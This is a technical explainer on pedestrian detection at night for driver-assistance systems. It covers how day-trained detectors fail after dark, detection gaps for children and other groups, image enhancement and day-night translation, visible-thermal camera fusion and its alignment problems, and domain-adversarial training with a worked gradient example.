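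Each pixel can also hold only a limited number of electrons, which limits the range of brightness the camera can record in one exposure (its dynamic range). Suppose the limit is 10,000 electrons, and a lit shop window is 5,000 times brighter than a coat in the shadow beside it. An exposure short enough to keep detail in the window gives each pixel of the coat 2 electrons, which is less than the read noise. Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture both, but a moving person changes position between the two. Too much light on a pedestrian may also be a problem. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, found that their night-time detector missed more of the people within 8 m of the car, and suggest that the car's headlights turned those people's legs into very bright spots.

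### How night images differ from the training images

Most street datasets contain far more daytime images than night images. CityPersons, a widely used pedestrian benchmark, has only daytime images. EuroCity Persons has both, but its training set contains 23,892 day images and 4,222 night images, according to *TripleA* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). A detector trained on such a set can reach a good average score while learning little about pedestrians at night.

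Night images have less contrast and colour and more motion blur. *2PCNet* (Kennerley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also mentions noise, glare, uneven lighting and poor focus, the last because a camera finds little to focus on in the dark. If the network relies on skin colour or a sharp outline around the legs, it will respond weakly when they are missing, even though a person might still recognise a pedestrian.

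The scenes may also differ, since night drives may pass through emptier streets or past people in heavier coats. Such differences affect scores considerably. In EuroCity Persons, the average number of pedestrians per image ranges from 1.8 in Leipzig, where it rained during recording, to 9.5 in Lyon, where crowds hid people behind one another. A difference between day and night scores may therefore have little to do with light.

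Event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, provide an example of mismatch without much loss of information. *eTraM* (2024), a traffic-monitoring study, compared detectors trained on two hours of daytime data with detectors trained on the same data plus 45 minutes from the night. The day-trained detectors did poorly at night, while those trained on both did about as well at night as by day. The sensor must have recorded enough at night for detection, although part of the gain could come from having more data.

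### Comparing day-trained and night-trained detectors

The same test for an ordinary camera needs three results from one detector design: trained on day and tested on night, trained and tested on night, and trained and tested on day. Writing $m(\text{training}, \text{test})$ for the miss rate, the total loss at night splits into two parts:

$$m(\text{day},\text{night}) - m(\text{day},\text{day}) = \big[m(\text{day},\text{night}) - m(\text{night},\text{night})\big] + \big[m(\text{night},\text{night}) - m(\text{day},\text{day})\big]$$

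The left bracket measures mismatch, the loss that disappears when the detector trains on night images. The right bracket measures how much harder the night test remains after suitable training, which includes the effect of lost information and any other difference between the two test sets.

Braun and colleagues ran this comparison with Faster R-CNN on EuroCity Persons, and cut the day and combined training sets to the size of the night one. These are their log-average miss rates, in per cent:

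| Trained on | Tested on day | Tested on night |
|---|---|---|
| Day images | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Night images | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| Both | 14.6 | 23.1 |

In this dataset, the day-trained detector lost 18.9 points after dark. The mismatch between daytime training images and nighttime test images accounts for 14.8 of those points (78%), and the remaining difficulty of night images accounts for 4.1. A detector trained on both day and night images also did as well by day as one trained only on daytime images, which suggests that adding night images does little harm to daytime detection.

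Cutting the training sets to equal size made the comparison between day and night fairer. With the full daytime set, the same detector's day score was 9.4% instead of 14.5%. Comparing that with the night detector's 18.6% would have put the remaining difficulty at 9.2 points instead of 4.1, only because the night detector had fewer training examples.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. When Braun and colleagues compared eastern and western Europe using 20 splits of the data, the standard deviation of the miss rate was between 0.5 and 2.4 points. They don't report this spread for day and night. The 14.8-point difference is well beyond such variation, but the 4.1-point difference could more easily be due to chance.

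The labels hide some of the lost information. Annotators can only draw boxes around people they can see, and in EuroCity Persons they marked doubtful cases as regions to ignore in scoring. A person they could not see in the dark would not count as a miss, so the 4.1 points probably underestimate what the camera failed to record. An engineer with paired thermal images can check this by labelling people on the thermal images, then asking other annotators to find them using only the visible images. The share they cannot find is a rough measure of the lost information.

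More recent results also show a gain from night training, though a smaller one. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLO and a detector from the open-source toolkit Pedestron on EuroCity Persons. Kennerley and colleagues used BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images from the United States. All the scores below are for night images.

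| Dataset and detector | Score | Trained on day | Trained on night | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons, Faster R-CNN (Braun and colleagues) | Miss rate, lower is better | 33.4 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| EuroCity Persons, Pedestron (George and colleagues) | Miss rate, lower is better | 20.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| EuroCity Persons, YOLO (George and colleagues) | Miss rate, lower is better | 19.0 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
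| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN (Kennerley and colleagues) | Average precision for pedestrians, higher is better | 50.0 | 52.1 | 2.1 |

The gains are not directly comparable, even between the miss-rate rows, because the studies score different sets of pedestrians. A large daytime training set can also make up for part of the mismatch, which may explain why the 2026 gains are smaller. *Cooperative Students* (2024) lists nearly as many night images as day images for training on BDD100K (32,998 and 36,728), but many night images contain no pedestrian. *Night-to-Day* (Althoupety, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports only 910 night images with at least one pedestrian in the validation set of 10,000 images. A night-trained detector may have been trained on too few pedestrians to set a meaningful upper limit.

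NightOwls is the largest of the three collections for night-time work. Ghari and colleagues list about 279,000 frames with 42,000 labelled pedestrians, from seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It has no daytime images. *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (2021) points out that a day-night comparison would need a separate daytime set such as Caltech. The camera, the country and the labelling rules would then change along with the light, so NightOwls is better suited to testing night detectors than to finding out why they fail.

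Another way to look for mismatch is to run different detectors on the same night images, since the lost information is then the same for all of them. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight ready-made detectors on images from four datasets. On average, the four general-purpose detectors missed 8.1% of adults by day and 12.7% at night, while the four built specifically for pedestrians missed 29.5% by day and 62.7% at night. The specialised detectors got much worse on the same images, so darkness alone cannot explain their failure. One likely reason is that developers often train such detectors on CityPersons, which has no night images. However, the study did not count false alarms, so the general-purpose detectors may have missed fewer people partly because their thresholds were looser.

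### Children, women and people with darker skin

Li and colleagues designed their study to find out whether detectors miss some groups more often than others. They labelled age and gender by hand, and used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K. All the people they labelled were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. These are the average miss rates of the eight detectors, in per cent:

| Group | Day | Night |
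|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The evidence is strongest for children. All eight detectors missed them more often than adults, both by day and at night. The night sample is small, since EuroCity Persons contributed only 68 children, so the night miss rate of 63% is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The 25-point difference between children and adults at night is still too large to be due to chance. The difference is already 22 points by day, so darkness adds little to it. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is size, because children fill smaller boxes and detectors miss small boxes more often. If so, better detection of small pedestrians would help children most.

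The detectors missed women slightly more often than men at night but not by day, and the night difference was statistically significant for six of the eight. Clothing, height and where people were walking could each contribute, but the comparison does not separate these factors.

The study neither supports nor rules out the claim that detectors miss people with darker skin more often at night. The measured difference goes the other way and isn't statistically significant. The published night percentages imply a sample of only about 119 people with darker skin, which leaves an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points in either direction. The sample also excludes anyone whose skin tone the annotators couldn't make out, and cameras may record those people worst.

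### Remedies that keep the visible camera

Labelling more night images is the most direct remedy for mismatch. In the test by George and colleagues, training on the full set of real night images cut the Pedestron detector's miss rate from 20.0% to 14.0%. Labels cannot restore details the camera never recorded, and they are slow to produce because annotators also struggle with dark images.

Brightening the image seems an obvious alternative, but it usually makes detection worse. Wang and colleagues explain why with a simple model, in which each pixel's value is the illumination $L$ times the reflectance of the scene $R$, plus noise $\varepsilon$. Raising the illumination to $L'$ gives

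$$L'R + \frac{L'}{L}\,\varepsilon$$

Brightening an image in software multiplies the noise by the same factor as the signal. If the 16-photon image from the earlier example is brightened a hundredfold, the coat's difference rises from 1.6 to 160 and the noise from 5 to 500, so the ratio stays at 0.32. Brightening can correct a mismatch in overall brightness, but it also makes the noise much more prominent than in any daylight training image.

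Wang and colleagues tested eleven image-enhancement methods on KAIST and EuroCity Persons, applying each before a detector trained on daytime images. Only a version of EnlightenGAN that they had retrained to make night images resemble daytime ones reduced the miss rate. In a separate test on EuroCity Persons, brightening alone raised the miss rate, removing noise alone lowered it, and doing both lowered it most. Noise removal estimates the clean image from neighbouring pixels and patterns learned in training, so it can recover a shape spread over many pixels but can only guess at details hidden by the noise.

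Translating night images into daytime ones changes more than brightness, because a network learns the whole difference in appearance. Althoupety and colleagues trained such a network on unpaired day and night images. A second network scored how closely its output resembled real daytime images, and a further penalty kept the content close to the original. They did not change the detector. With Faster R-CNN, average precision for pedestrians rose from 40.4 to 41.3 on BDD100K and from 54.9 to 56.9 on EuroCity Persons.

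These gains are small, and translation can make detection worse. CycleGAN, a well-known translation network, lowered the BDD100K score from 40.4 to 30.1 in the same comparison. When Althoupety and colleagues removed the penalty on content from their own network, the score fell to 18.5. Translation can correct colours and contrast that don't match the training images, but where the camera recorded nothing, the network has to fill the gap with made-up detail, and may paint over a real pedestrian or draw one who isn't there. The network must also run on every frame before the detector can start, which adds delay before braking.

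Translating daytime images into night ones avoids that delay, because it happens during training. George and colleagues adapted an image generator to turn labelled daytime images into night scenes, and reused the original boxes as labels. This only works if the pedestrians stay where they were, so they penalised the generator for distorting, moving or removing people. To keep the rest of the scene intact, they also used a separate network to compare small patches of each image before and after translation. The synthetic images cut the Pedestron detector's miss rate from 20.0% to 16.0%, two-thirds of the improvement that real night labels gave. They cut YOLO's from 19.0% to 18.0%, a third of the improvement from real labels.

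Adding labelled real night images equal to 20% of the number of synthetic ones brought Pedestron to 14.0%, the same as with the full set of real night images. How much labelling this saves therefore depends on how many synthetic images there are. The quality of the generator also matters. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) reports that some translation methods made detectors perform worse on BDD100K than no adaptation. Translation can add unlabelled objects, which the detector then learns to treat as background.

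Day-to-night adaptation uses unlabelled night images to train the detector itself. *AFAN* (2021), which claims to be the first to do this for pedestrians, reports a 5.1% improvement over a day-trained Faster R-CNN on EuroCity Persons. Kennerley and colleagues used two copies of the detector, a teacher that predicts boxes on night images and a student that learns from those boxes. But the teacher is confident only about the well-lit parts of a scene, so the student never learns about the dark parts.

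To get round this, they had the teacher also score the regions that the student proposed, and gave its less confident predictions a lower weight. They shrank the student's night images early in training, so that large, easy pedestrians became examples of small ones. They also added artificial glare, blur and noise to the labelled daytime images. Average precision for pedestrians on BDD100K rose from 50.0 to 54.4, above the 52.1 of the night-trained detector, which was trained without daytime labels.

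Other adaptation methods did much worse in that comparison. Adversarial adaptation, here between day and night, scored 50.4, barely above the unadapted detector. Three teacher-student methods scored below the unadapted detector, between 42.3 and 46.5. One of them was Adaptive Teacher, the baseline over which *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) later reported a 9.2% gain from day to night on BDD100K. That gain covers all object classes and a different split of the data, but a buyer should still ask for the unadapted score, because beating another adaptation method may mean little if that method had made the detector worse.

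Neither adaptation nor translation can supply missing light. Wang and colleagues' full method translates labelled day images to night, brightens them, removes the noise and trains the detector on the result. On KAIST's night images, it lowered the miss rate from 77.1% to 64.2%, so by this measure the detector still missed most pedestrians. Some of them may be impossible to find in the visible images, since KAIST's original annotators could also see the thermal ones. To detect those people, the car needs more light on the scene, a camera that collects more light, or a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light.

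## Choosing how to use a thermal camera

A carmaker can build a detector that combines visible and thermal images on the road, runs on thermal images alone, or accepts whichever kind is available. It can also leave the thermal camera out of the car and use thermal images only to train a better visible-light detector. The choice determines which images the carmaker has to record and label, whether two cameras must stay aligned for the life of the car, and what the car can still detect after a camera fails.

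| Arrangement | Training images and labels | Calibration between cameras | Cameras in the car | If a camera fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras, combined on the road | Paired images with labels | For recording and for the life of the car | Visible and thermal | Works on one image, possibly worse than a single-camera detector |
| Thermal alone | Labelled visible images and unlabelled thermal ones; some methods also need pairs or thermal labels | Only for recording, and only if the method needs pairs | Thermal | No detection |
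| Visible alone, thermal used in training | Labelled visible images, plus pairs without thermal labels | Only for recording | Visible | No detection |
| One detector for either kind of image | Visible and thermal images, with labels for at least one kind | None, unless the car merges the results | Either or both | Continues on the other camera, if fitted |

Transferring labels from visible to thermal images makes a thermal detector affordable, because the carmaker can reuse the boxes already drawn on its visible-light images instead of paying annotators to draw new ones on thermal images. It still has to buy the thermal camera, and it needs some labelled thermal images for testing. The transfer does not improve the visible-light detector at night, which still receives the same dark images and misses the same people.

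### Combining both cameras on the road

Fusion combines the visible and thermal images, usually by processing each in its own branch of the network and merging the feature maps partway through. *InfraNet* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors built on the same YOLO design, using M³FD, a set of 4,200 visible-thermal pairs with six object classes. The thermal-only detector reached an mAP of 84.8. Adding visible images only during training raised this to 86.2, and using both images during detection raised it to 89.9. Fusion nearly doubled the network, from 28 to 54 million parameters, but added only about a millisecond per image on a fast desktop graphics card.

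A fusion detector can do worse than a thermal-only one when the visible image is poor, because the bad visible features mix with the good thermal ones. Feng and colleagues added artificial fog to the visible images of LLVIP, a pedestrian dataset from surveillance cameras, and left the thermal images unchanged. In the heaviest fog, a fusion detector that gave the visible features full weight scored 92.6, while an ordinary thermal-only YOLO detector scored 95.2 on the same dataset.

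Feng and colleagues' remedy is a small network that outputs a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies the visible features by $q$ and strengthens the thermal features when $q$ is below 0.5. With it, the score stayed at about 97 at every fog level. However, $q$ fell only from 0.441 in the lightest fog to 0.434 in the heaviest, and it rose slightly when they degraded the brightness instead. The detector seems to have become robust mostly by always relying less on the visible image. A car would therefore need a separate check for a blocked or broken camera.

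Thermal images can also be unreliable. *TriNetra* (2026) describes a surveillance system that computes a reliability signal from each thermal frame and uses it in both the detector and the tracker. The signal helped detection when the thermal images were corrupted, but it did not improve tracking.

### Why paired images are expensive

Fusion relies on a pedestrian appearing at the same place in both images. Two cameras side by side see the person from slightly different positions, so the images differ by an offset that depends on distance:

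$$\text{offset in pixels} = \frac{F \times \text{distance between the cameras}}{\text{distance to the person}}$$

Here $F$ is the focal length in pixels, which is 686 for the thermal camera assumed earlier. With the cameras 20 cm apart and both images at the same scale, the offset is 14 pixels for a person 10 m away and 5 pixels at 30 m. For a person half a metre wide, the offset is 40% of their width at any distance. The box from one image would then have an IoU of 0.43 with the person in the other, which counts as a miss.

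Shifting one image by a fixed amount corrects the offset at only one distance. A shift that lines up people at 30 m leaves a 9-pixel error at 10 m. To correct every distance at once, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Pedestrian Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Using Multi-spectral Cameras*, used two colour cameras to measure depth and then calculated where each point should appear in the thermal image. They calibrated the rig with a checkerboard made of different materials, so the pattern showed up in both kinds of image. They consider it impossible to align whole images with just one colour camera and one thermal camera. KAIST's beam splitter avoids the problem, but it is another precise optical part to mount and protect.

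The cameras must also record at the same moment. If they run independently at 30 images a second, even the closest frames can be 17 milliseconds apart. When the car turns at 10 degrees per second, that delay shifts the whole image by 2 pixels. Chen and Huang matched frames by software timestamps and corrected them by hand, but they recommend a shared electronic trigger instead. *TriDifNet* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicle motion and differences in lens distortion as further causes of misalignment.

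Some error remains even after visible and thermal images are carefully aligned. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) measured this error at 70 landmarks in drone images of buildings. The average was 3.9 pixels, and one landmark in twenty was off by more than 7.4 pixels. Alignment is unlikely to be easier for cameras on a car in traffic, where much of the scene is moving.

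An error of that size can make adding a thermal camera much worse than using the visible camera alone. *NatureFusion* (2026) merged each visible-thermal pair into a single picture and ran seven existing detectors on the result, then shifted the thermal image sideways by 8 pixels, or about 1% of its width. For some fusion methods, the average precision fell from above 31 to below 12, while the unmerged visible image scored 35.8. The paper's own method stayed between 32.7 and 36.2 at shifts of up to 32 pixels, and still recovered about 22% of the pedestrians that the detectors missed in the visible images.

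The test is harsh because the seven detectors had not trained on misaligned images. Many fusion networks train on what *Strip-Fusion* (2026) calls "weakly aligned" pairs, which do not match pixel for pixel but are close enough for reasonable detection. These networks should tolerate small shifts better.

Larger alignment errors cause trouble even for networks trained on them. In *Bridging Severe Cross-Modal Misalignment*, Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026) rotated the thermal images of a drone dataset by 15 to 30 degrees, which moved vehicles by tens or hundreds of pixels. The best thermal-only detector reached an mAP of 61.6, matching or beating three of the six two-camera detectors. Their own design, which estimates and reverses the rotation, scored 69.7. Car cameras would not normally drift that far apart, but the result shows that fusion needs either good alignment or a network that can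 restore it.

Visible and thermal images are also misaligned in public driving datasets. Ming and colleagues list FLIR as misaligned and KAIST as partly misaligned. Misalignment complicates labelling too, because one box cannot fit the person in both images.

### Learning from pairs but driving with the thermal camera alone

A carmaker can align visible and thermal images once, while recording its training data, and then sell cars with only a thermal camera. In *Illumination-Aware Hallucination-Based Domain Adaptation for Thermal Pedestrian Detection*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict from a thermal image the features that a visible-light network would have produced for the same scene. They call this modality hallucination. On the road, the detector combines the predicted features with the thermal ones and needs no visible image.

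The prediction is difficult because a street can look much the same to a thermal camera at noon and at midnight, while the visible image changes from bright to nearly black. If every training pair counted equally, the network would have to predict two very different answers from similar inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore gave dark pairs less weight:

$$L = \frac{W}{n}\sum_i H(v_i, p_i), \qquad W = \begin{cases}0.2 & \text{if the visible image's mean brightness is 70 or less}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

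Here, $v_i$ is a real visible feature, $p_i$ is the predicted one and $n$ is the number of features. $H$ is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that, so a few very wrong predictions cannot dominate training. For example, an error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5 in a bright pair and 0.5 in a dark one, whereas half the squared error would be 4.5.

These are the log-average miss rates on KAIST, in per cent, for detectors based on YOLOv3:

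| Images used on the road | All images | Night images |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal only | 31.05 | 15.40 |
| Thermal only, with predicted visible features | 23.49 | 9.64 |
| Visible and thermal | 17.75 | 8.36 |

Across all images, the predicted features closed 57% of the gap between thermal-only detection and fusion, and at night they closed 82%. By day, the fusion detector still had a clearly lower miss rate, 22.39% against 30.11%. On this evidence, a real visible camera adds little at night but a good deal in daylight.

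Two checks suggest that the visible images were responsible for the gain. When Xie and colleagues kept the extra branch but stopped training it to match visible features, the benefit disappeared, so the larger network did not cause the gain. The lower weight for dark pairs improved the miss rate by 2.2 points. Leaving out the night pairs was worse than giving every pair full weight, so they still contain something useful.

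Changing the base detector helped more than adding the predicted features. Replacing YOLOv3 with the newer YOLOv7 lowered the miss rate by 8.84 points, from 23.49% to 14.65%, while the predicted features lowered it by 7.56 points. A buyer comparing adaptation methods should therefore check that they use the same base detector.

This approach does not reduce the need for labels, since all three detectors in the table were trained on KAIST's labelled thermal images. It also requires paired visible and thermal images. It suits a company that already has such data and wants to avoid putting a second camera in every car. A company that has unpaired images, with labels for only the visible ones, needs a different method.

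### What a thermal camera cannot record

A thermal camera distinguishes a pedestrian from the background by temperature, and clothes reduce the difference. As a rough estimate, the outside of a person's clothes is warmer than the air by

$$(T_{\text{skin}} - T_{\text{air}}) \times \frac{R_{\text{air}}}{R_{\text{air}} + R_{\text{clothes}}}$$

where the two $R$ values measure how well the clothes and the thin layer of air around them insulate. The table uses a skin temperature of 33 °C and typical values for insulation.

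| Conditions | Clothes warmer than the air by |
|---|---|
| 0 °C, shirt | 20 °C |
| 0 °C, heavy coat | 9 °C |
| 0 °C, heavy coat, strong wind | 4 °C |
| 28 °C, shirt | 3 °C |

Thermal cameras can typically register differences of less than 0.1 °C, so even a 3 °C difference is easy to measure. But walls, trees and roads also vary by several degrees. After a hot day, the asphalt may be warmer than the pedestrian's shirt, so the person appears as a dark shape on a bright road. At some point in the evening the two temperatures can be equal, and much of the person's outline disappears.

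Chen and Huang show two pedestrians on a hot, sunny day who are no brighter than their surroundings. They also warn that someone in heavy layers may not stand out, but give no measurements for clothing. The measured evidence for warm backgrounds comes from Xie and colleagues, whose thermal detector missed 30.11% of pedestrians by day and only 9.64% at night. They attribute the difference to sunlight, and show their detector mistaking sun-warmed tree trunks for people. However, the day and night images come from different drives, so sunlight may not explain the whole difference.

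A thermal camera can't sit behind an ordinary windscreen, where carmakers usually put the visible-light camera, because glass blocks long-wave infrared. A lens mounted outside is exposed to dirt, stones and ice. Chen and Huang protected their colour cameras with a clear acrylic sheet but had to cut a hole in it for the thermal lens, because acrylic would have blocked most or all of the radiation. A thermal camera also cannot detect a person standing behind the glass of a bus shelter.

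Rain absorbs and scatters some of the thermal radiation, leaves a film of water on the lens, and cools pedestrians' clothes towards the temperature of the street. It is hard to tell from the usual tests how many more pedestrians a detector misses as a result. Xie and colleagues report results only for day and night, and Chen and Huang did not sort their images by weather. Feng and colleagues tested fog, but added it only to the visible images.

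Thermal cameras' low resolution limits the range at which they can detect pedestrians. A person 25 m away is about 100 pixels tall in EuroCity Persons' visible images, but only 47 in images from the thermal camera assumed earlier. More than half of the pedestrians in Chen and Huang's dataset are less than 50 pixels tall. Chen and Huang also had to reduce their colour images to the thermal camera's resolution to match the two cameras, losing detail.

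Thermal images also lack colour and most surface texture, which help to distinguish a person from a post or a tree. No experiment here measures the effect of that loss alone. Fusion's 7.7-point daytime advantage over Xie and colleagues' thermal detector gives a rough idea of the effect's size, but it also includes everything else that the visible camera contributes.

### Using thermal images only to train a visible-light detector

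A carmaker that does not want to install thermal cameras can still use thermal images to train its detector. In *Learning Cross-Modal Deep Representations for Robust Pedestrian Detection*, Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to reconstruct small patches of thermal image from the matching patches of colour image. An existing detector chose the patches, and the thermal images served as the correct answers, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand for this step. A tree trunk and a person can look alike in a colour image, but usually only the person is warm. To predict the thermal patch, the network has to learn the visible details that distinguish them.

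They then copied the trained layers into one half of a two-part detector and trained the whole detector on labelled colour images. On the road, it needs only a colour camera. These are its log-average miss rates on KAIST, in per cent:

| Detector | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| One part, no thermal training | 52.44 | 58.97 |
| Two parts, no thermal training | 50.71 | 57.65 |
| Two parts, one trained to predict thermal patches | 47.30 | 54.78 |

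The total improvement at night was 4.2 points, but 1.3 of those came from making the network larger. The thermal training contributed 2.9 points at night and 3.4 by day. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method is especially useful in the dark, but they base this on a comparison with an older detector that used hand-designed features, and their own controls do not support it. More likely, the network learned to make better use of the light the camera had recorded, which helps at any hour.

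The method adds no hardware, and the training pairs can come from different streets and a different camera than the detector will use. On the Caltech dataset, a detector trained with KAIST's thermal images had a miss rate of 10.69%, compared with 12.51% for a version trained on KAIST's colour images alone. But the KAIST test covered only pedestrians more than 55 pixels tall. With the lens assumed earlier, those pedestrians are within 21 m, and a car at 40 mph needs 32 m to stop.

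### Detecting with whichever camera works

A single detector that accepts either kind of image would keep working after one camera failed. It could be trained on unpaired visible and thermal images, and the cameras would not need to line up. However, the network would have to use the same weights to recognise a pedestrian from reflected light and from heat. Changes that improve detection in thermal images could worsen it in visible ones, so tests should score the detector on both.

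Feng and colleagues describe their framework as supporting "flexible" use with two cameras or one, which can be misleading because they train an independent network for each case. A car would need to carry both networks and switch to the thermal-only one if the visible camera failed.

A simpler way to cope when one camera fails is to run a separate detector for each camera and combine their results. Chen and Huang trained one classifier per type of image and combined the confidence scores, so that they could add or remove a source without retraining the other classifiers. Colour and thermal images together gave their best log-average miss rate, 9%. But they left out every frame without a pedestrian, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on empty roads. Feng and colleagues note that combining results is often less accurate than merging features when both cameras work well, and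 that it doubles the computation.

If the car brakes only when the visible and thermal detectors agree, it will have fewer false alarms, but it won't brake for a pedestrian on an unlit road who appears only in the thermal image. If it accepts a detection from either camera, it will detect that pedestrian but also have the false alarms of both. A misalignment of a few pixels between the images does less harm under the second rule, because the worst result is usually two boxes for the same pedestrian. For a carmaker that already has a good daytime detector, the safest start is probably to add an independent thermal detector and let the car brake on its detections alone after dark.

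## Aligning visible and thermal features with a domain classifier, without paired images

Adversarial alignment can be used to train an independent thermal detector without thermal labels. The detector learns from labelled visible images while its backbone learns to produce features that do not reveal which camera took the image. If this works, the layers that predict boxes from visible features can also predict them from thermal features.

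### Two networks with opposite objectives

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) presented the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* and used it to classify digits and traffic signs. Their network has three parts. The feature extractor, which in a detector is the backbone, turns the image into features. The label predictor, which in a detector is everything after the backbone, turns the features into a prediction. The domain classifier, a small network, outputs the probability $p$ that the features came from the target domain, here a thermal image. Its loss is $-\ln p$ for a thermal image and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a visible one.

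Training looks for a balance between two objectives:

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\left[\sum_{\text{visible}} L_{\text{det}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{all images}} L_{\text{dom}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right]$$

Here $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the weights of the feature extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier. The detection loss $L_{\text{det}}$ requires labelled boxes, so it is computed only on visible images. The domain classifier's loss $L_{\text{dom}}$ requires only knowing which camera took each image, so it is computed on all of them. Because of the minus sign, maximising over $\theta_d$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising over $\theta_f$ makes its task as hard as possible. $\lambda$ sets how much $L_{\text{dom}}$ counts relative to $L_{\text{det}}$.

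Each training step then changes the weights as follows, with learning rate $\mu$:

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial\theta_y},\qquad
\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_d},\qquad
\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

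Only the last update is unusual, because it needs $-\lambda$ where standard software would add the gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. It has no weights to learn, and the engineer removes it and the domain classifier after training, so neither slows the finished detector.

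### One step by hand

Suppose the feature extractor outputs a single number, 0.5, for a thermal image, and the domain classifier multiplies it by a weight of 2. The result is 1, and the logistic function turns this into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}=0.73$$

The classifier correctly assigns a fairly high probability to the image being thermal. The gradient of its loss with respect to the feature is $(p-1)\times 2=-0.54$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so without reversal, at a learning rate of 1, the feature would rise to 1.04 and $p$ to 0.89, making the cameras easier to tell apart.

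With $\lambda=0.1$, the reversal layer turns −0.54 into +0.054. The feature falls from 0.5 to 0.446 and $p$ falls to 0.71, so the thermal image now looks slightly more like a visible one. In the same step, the classifier's own weight rises from 2 to 2.13, because its gradient is not reversed. Together the two changes leave $p$ at 0.72. (In a real network, the feature is not a free number, and the gradient travels on to the backbone's weights.)

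A visible image with the same feature value would have its feature moved in the opposite direction. The classifier would misclassify the image, and the gradient on the feature would be $0.73\times 2=1.46$. Reversal would change this to −0.146, which would move the feature up towards "thermal".

The reversed gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier's prediction is close to certain. At $p=0.99$ the gradient on the thermal feature is only −0.02, which becomes 0.002 after reversal and weighting. This is a problem for visible and thermal images, because a classifier can easily tell them apart at first. Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative in which the feature extractor minimises the classifier's loss with the domain labels swapped. In the same example, this gives a weighted gradient of 0.198, about a hundred times as large. They saw no significant improvement from it, but their image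 sets differed less than visible and thermal images do.

Code for this method exists in two versions, which apply $\lambda$ in different places. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the journal version, moves $\lambda$ from the reversal layer to the domain loss, so the layer multiplies the gradient by −1. The backbone receives the same gradient in both versions, but in the journal version the domain classifier's gradient is also multiplied by $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$ with plain gradient descent, the classifier learns ten times more slowly, so a setting copied from one version may not work in the other.

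### Why the images need no partners

The domain classifier's loss is a sum over single images. Each term depends only on that image's features and on which camera took it, so shuffling the thermal files would not change the total. A carmaker with visible images from Munich and thermal images from Oslo can therefore use this method.

What has to match is how often each feature value occurs. Suppose a feature is either high or low, and it is high in 80% of thermal images and 20% of visible ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs 0.8 for a high value and 0.2 for a low one, and its average loss is 0.50. If the feature is equally often high in both collections, the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 every time, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. In general, if $s(f)$ and $t(f)$ describe how common a feature value $f$ is among visible and thermal images, the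 best output is

$$p^*(f)=\frac{t(f)}{s(f)+t(f)}$$

and the average loss reaches its maximum of 0.69 only when $s$ and $t$ are the same everywhere. The backbone's objective therefore leads towards identical distributions of features.

Even when the visible and thermal feature distributions are identical, a thermal pedestrian may not get the features of a visible pedestrian. The distributions could also match if it got the features of a visible post. During training, only the visible labels steer the backbone towards the right match.

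### What the theory guarantees

Ganin and Lempitsky justify the method with a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For any classifier $h$, such as one that decides whether a patch of the image contains a person,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+C$$

| Term | Meaning here | Can the engineer measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_T(h)$ | Error on thermal images | Not without thermal labels |
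| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | Error on visible images | Yes |
| $d(S,T)$ | How differently classifiers can behave on the two kinds of image | Roughly, from the domain classifier's errors |
| $C$ | Combined error, on both kinds of image, of the best single classifier for these features | Not without thermal labels |

Any two classifiers the detector could learn disagree on some fraction of visible patches and some fraction of thermal ones. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any such pair. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of visible patches and 45% of thermal ones, and no other pair gives a larger difference, $d$ is 0.8 and the bound allows 40 percentage points of extra error on thermal images. The visible labels cannot rule out that extra error, because both classifiers may do well on visible images.

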